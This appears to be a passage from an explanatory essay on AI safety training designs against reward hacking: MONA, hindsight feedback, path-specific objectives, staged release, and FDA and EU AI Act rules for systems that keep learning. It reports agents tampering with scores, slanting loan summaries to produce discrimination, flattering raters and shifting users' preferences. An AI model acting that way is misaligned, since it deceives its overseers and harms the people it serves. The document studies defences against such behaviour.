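An overseer cannot approve a good action if they fail to see its value. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have difficulty learning such a move. They prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do from each position, MONA earns at least as much measured reward as the expert. MONA can therefore improve on imitation, but it will usually earn less than ordinary reinforcement learning.

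Developers can trade some safety for performance by training the agent to look several steps ahead. In the grid, looking further ahead made cheating more likely, but when the approval contained random errors, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. If blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, the agent could safely be trained to look further ahead. In practice, developers won't know how many steps the shortest harmful strategy takes, so they have to guess cautiously.

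Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. The follow-up post points out that ordinary RLHF on chatbot replies is already similar to MONA, since people rate each reply separately. A developer gives up the protection this provides when it starts rewarding an agent for the final result of a long task.

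### Judging before or after the result

MONA relies on people judging an agent's actions before seeing the consequences, which Silver and Sutton want agents to stop depending on. It also conflicts with hindsight feedback, which Liang and colleagues introduced because human raters are bad at predicting consequences. In this invented example, the manager can either rate each of the purchasing agent's plans in advance or score the plan's result afterwards.

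| Plan | True quality | Rating beforehand | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdy chairs | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Chairs that look good in photographs | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Ordinary chairs and a flattering note | 6 | 4 | 9 |

Neither training on ratings given beforehand nor training on scores given afterwards selects the best chairs. The manager overestimates photogenic chairs beforehand, so the ratings favour them. The later scores correct that mistake but reward the flattering note.

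Farquhar and colleagues tested a form of hindsight in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen model, let it decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval instead of asking an overseer. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would treat English and Welsh applicants differently. Short-sighted training no longer prevented the cheating, because the approval now depended on an outcome the agent could influence.

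This is consistent with Liang and colleagues' results. Their chatbot can also raise its hindsight score by influencing what the customer does, as the loan agent influenced the frozen model. That is mostly harmless in their shopping tasks, where the score is highest when the customer buys a suitable product at a low price, but in the loan task the score rewarded discrimination. Hindsight therefore helps when the main problem is that raters forecast poorly, but it can do harm if the measure of the outcome is wrong.

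The choice between them is partly a matter of degree. In Farquhar and colleagues' account, approval is safest when the overseer judges whether an action would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive option is to judge whether it would help the agent finish, which Farquhar and colleagues expect will often be the right choice. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, simulate the outcome or wait for the real one, but each gives the agent more to exploit. For example, traders in a market might notice the slant in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was likely to succeed.

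Judging an action after its result is known suits tasks where the result comes quickly, the agent can't easily alter the record, and people are poor at predicting the result, such as whether a delivery will arrive or a program will run. Judging it beforehand is better when a mistake would be irreversible, or when the outcome is itself a person's mood or opinion, provided that someone can assess the step. This applies to an agent that gives emotional support, since the users it harms may be the ones who rate it highly. The purchasing agent needs both kinds of judgement. The office could score its delivery forecasts against the courier's records, but have someone approve its messages to the manager and its requests for new permissions.

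An overseer can also learn from past outcomes. A manager who has seen photogenic chairs break will rate the next order for them lower, even though training never uses an order's own later score to reward it. Heath's classifiers are a simple version of this. Learning from outcomes recovers some of the lost information, but a manager who enjoyed the flattering notes might also learn to approve more of them.

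### Leaving the user's preferences out of the reward

Another approach lets the agent plan ahead but gives it no credit for effects that pass through something it should not use, such as a person's political views. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls such a thing "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate.

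Let U be the total reward, a the agent's action and Z the delicate part of the world, such as a user's interests. Ordinary training maximises U(a, Z(a)), where Z(a) is how the interests develop if the agent takes action a. A path-specific objective maximises U(a, Z(d)), where Z(d) is how those interests would develop under a default action d. The agent is still rewarded for serving the user's interests, but not for changing them.

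Suppose a user clicks on 40% of chess videos and 30% of baking videos, and a month of baking videos would raise the baking rate to 60%. With ordinary training, the agent recommends baking until the user prefers it, because the expected clicks over the next hundred recommendations are 60 for baking and 40 for chess. A path-specific objective counts baking at the original 30%, so the agent recommends chess, which has 40 expected clicks compared with 30 for baking.

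The method still lets an agent respond to changes it did not seek. In the paper's example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent values its plans as if the person will stay where they are, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short route.

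All this requires a causal model. Designers have to decide what counts as delicate, which is partly a moral choice, and work out what affects it, how it affects the reward, and how it would have developed without the agent's influence. They also need to observe it, which is hard for beliefs. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot measure the path-specific effect, because it combines the result of one action with the interests a user would have had after another. Nobody can observe both in the same person, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

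Designers can estimate Z(d) by simulating a harmless default policy, by using a rule for how interests usually change, or by assuming they stay the same. The framework also covers several earlier proposals, such as decoupled approval, which estimates what the feedback would have been under a different action drawn from the same policy.

The team tested the three estimates on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. All of them slowed the change in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But the interests still drifted. The simulated users came to like whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their interests. Removing the incentive to change people protects them only if unintended influence is unlikely to do much harm. If popular baking videos happen to include political complaints, a path-specific recommender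 may still spread those complaints.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's method does not distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and neither do the "safe shifts" that Carroll and colleagues propose. But safe shifts penalise a change, whereas Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's method only removes the reward for it.

### Testing each update before release

Developers can also control when an agent's learning takes effect. In a staged system, they log outcomes, train a new version away from users and release it only if it passes testing, as Cursor does with Composer. The weights stay fixed between releases.

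Delaying training gives people time to check the evidence. If the office's supplier waits a month before training on a batch of orders, late complaints and returns can reach the log. Staff can compare the scores with the forms the manager filled in and remove any scores that the agent changed. They can also give the old and new versions of the agent the same requests and see whether the new one sends more flattering notes.

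But staging doesn't change what training rewards, so a flattering note that earned a 9 is still logged as a 9. The tests help only if they measure something the reward leaves out. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o with users didn't do this. For such a test, the supplier could have someone who has had no contact with the agent inspect the chairs and ask the cleaners about the packaging.

A test that works can stop working once it is added to the reward, as happened with Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which breed resistant bacteria. Even a test kept out of the reward may become less useful with heavy use. A company that updates its agent every five hours makes about 1,750 release decisions a year, and each one selects for versions that pass the test, whether or not they are safe.

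To correct a bad version after release, people must notice the problem, find a fix that doesn't break the agent, and replace the running version before it causes serious harm. Farquhar and colleagues think these conditions mostly hold today but may not for more capable agents. Staging also misses changes in an agent's memory, unless developers test and release new memories the same way as new weights.

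### Rules for systems that keep learning

Regulators have adopted forms of staged release. In the United States, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can include a predetermined change control plan in its first application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that once the FDA has authorised the planned changes, the maker can carry them out without a new application, which is particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

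Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. For example, the maker of a program that looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the result only if it misses no more strokes than before. The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024 and published the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. Its recommendations do not bind manufacturers.

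These plans combine some of the advantages of frozen and live systems. The software can learn from new cases, but the limits on what may change and the tests it must pass are fixed in advance. This suits a stroke detector, whose maker can say beforehand what would count as an improvement. Such a plan would be much harder to write for a general assistant that picks up new tasks from its users.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. A clear example is a hiring system that wrongly rejects a group of applicants and so never collects evidence that they would have done well. The article does not prescribe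 a training method. Its wording could arguably also cover an agent that sways the people who rate it, but it does not mention manipulation of feedback.

The act also allows for planned changes. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. According to Recital 155, monitoring after release should help providers deal more quickly with risks from systems that continue to learn.

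Under the original act, Article 15 would have applied to many high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. An amending regulation followed on 8 July 2026, and the binding dates are those in the amended act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes. An agent that buys office chairs would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 15 would not apply to it.

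### The designs and the four routes

The table compares how each design treats the purchasing agent's four routes to a high score.

| Design | Buying better | Altering the score | Influencing the scorer | Passing on costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after the result | Rewarded once the benefit is visible | Still pays if the agent can reach the record | False promises stop paying, but flattery still works | Missed unless the rater learns of them |
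| MONA | Rewarded if the overseer foresees the benefit | Preparing to tamper earns nothing, but one-step tampering still pays | Gradual influence earns nothing, but a misleading request can still win approval | Discouraged only if the overseer foresees them |
| Decoupled approval | Rewarded if the supervisor foresees the benefit | No advantage if tampering raises all ratings equally | No advantage on the same condition, which a self-praising note breaks | Discouraged only if the supervisor considers them |
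| Path-specific objective | Rewarded, except for benefits that come through the delicate state | No advantage if the designers treat the record as delicate and model it correctly | No advantage if they do the same for the scorer's mood and preferences | Unaffected if the reward leaves them out |
| Staged release, including change control plans | Rewarded as before, after a delay | Caught if testers have independent records | Caught only if a test measures it | Caught only if a test covers the people who bear them |
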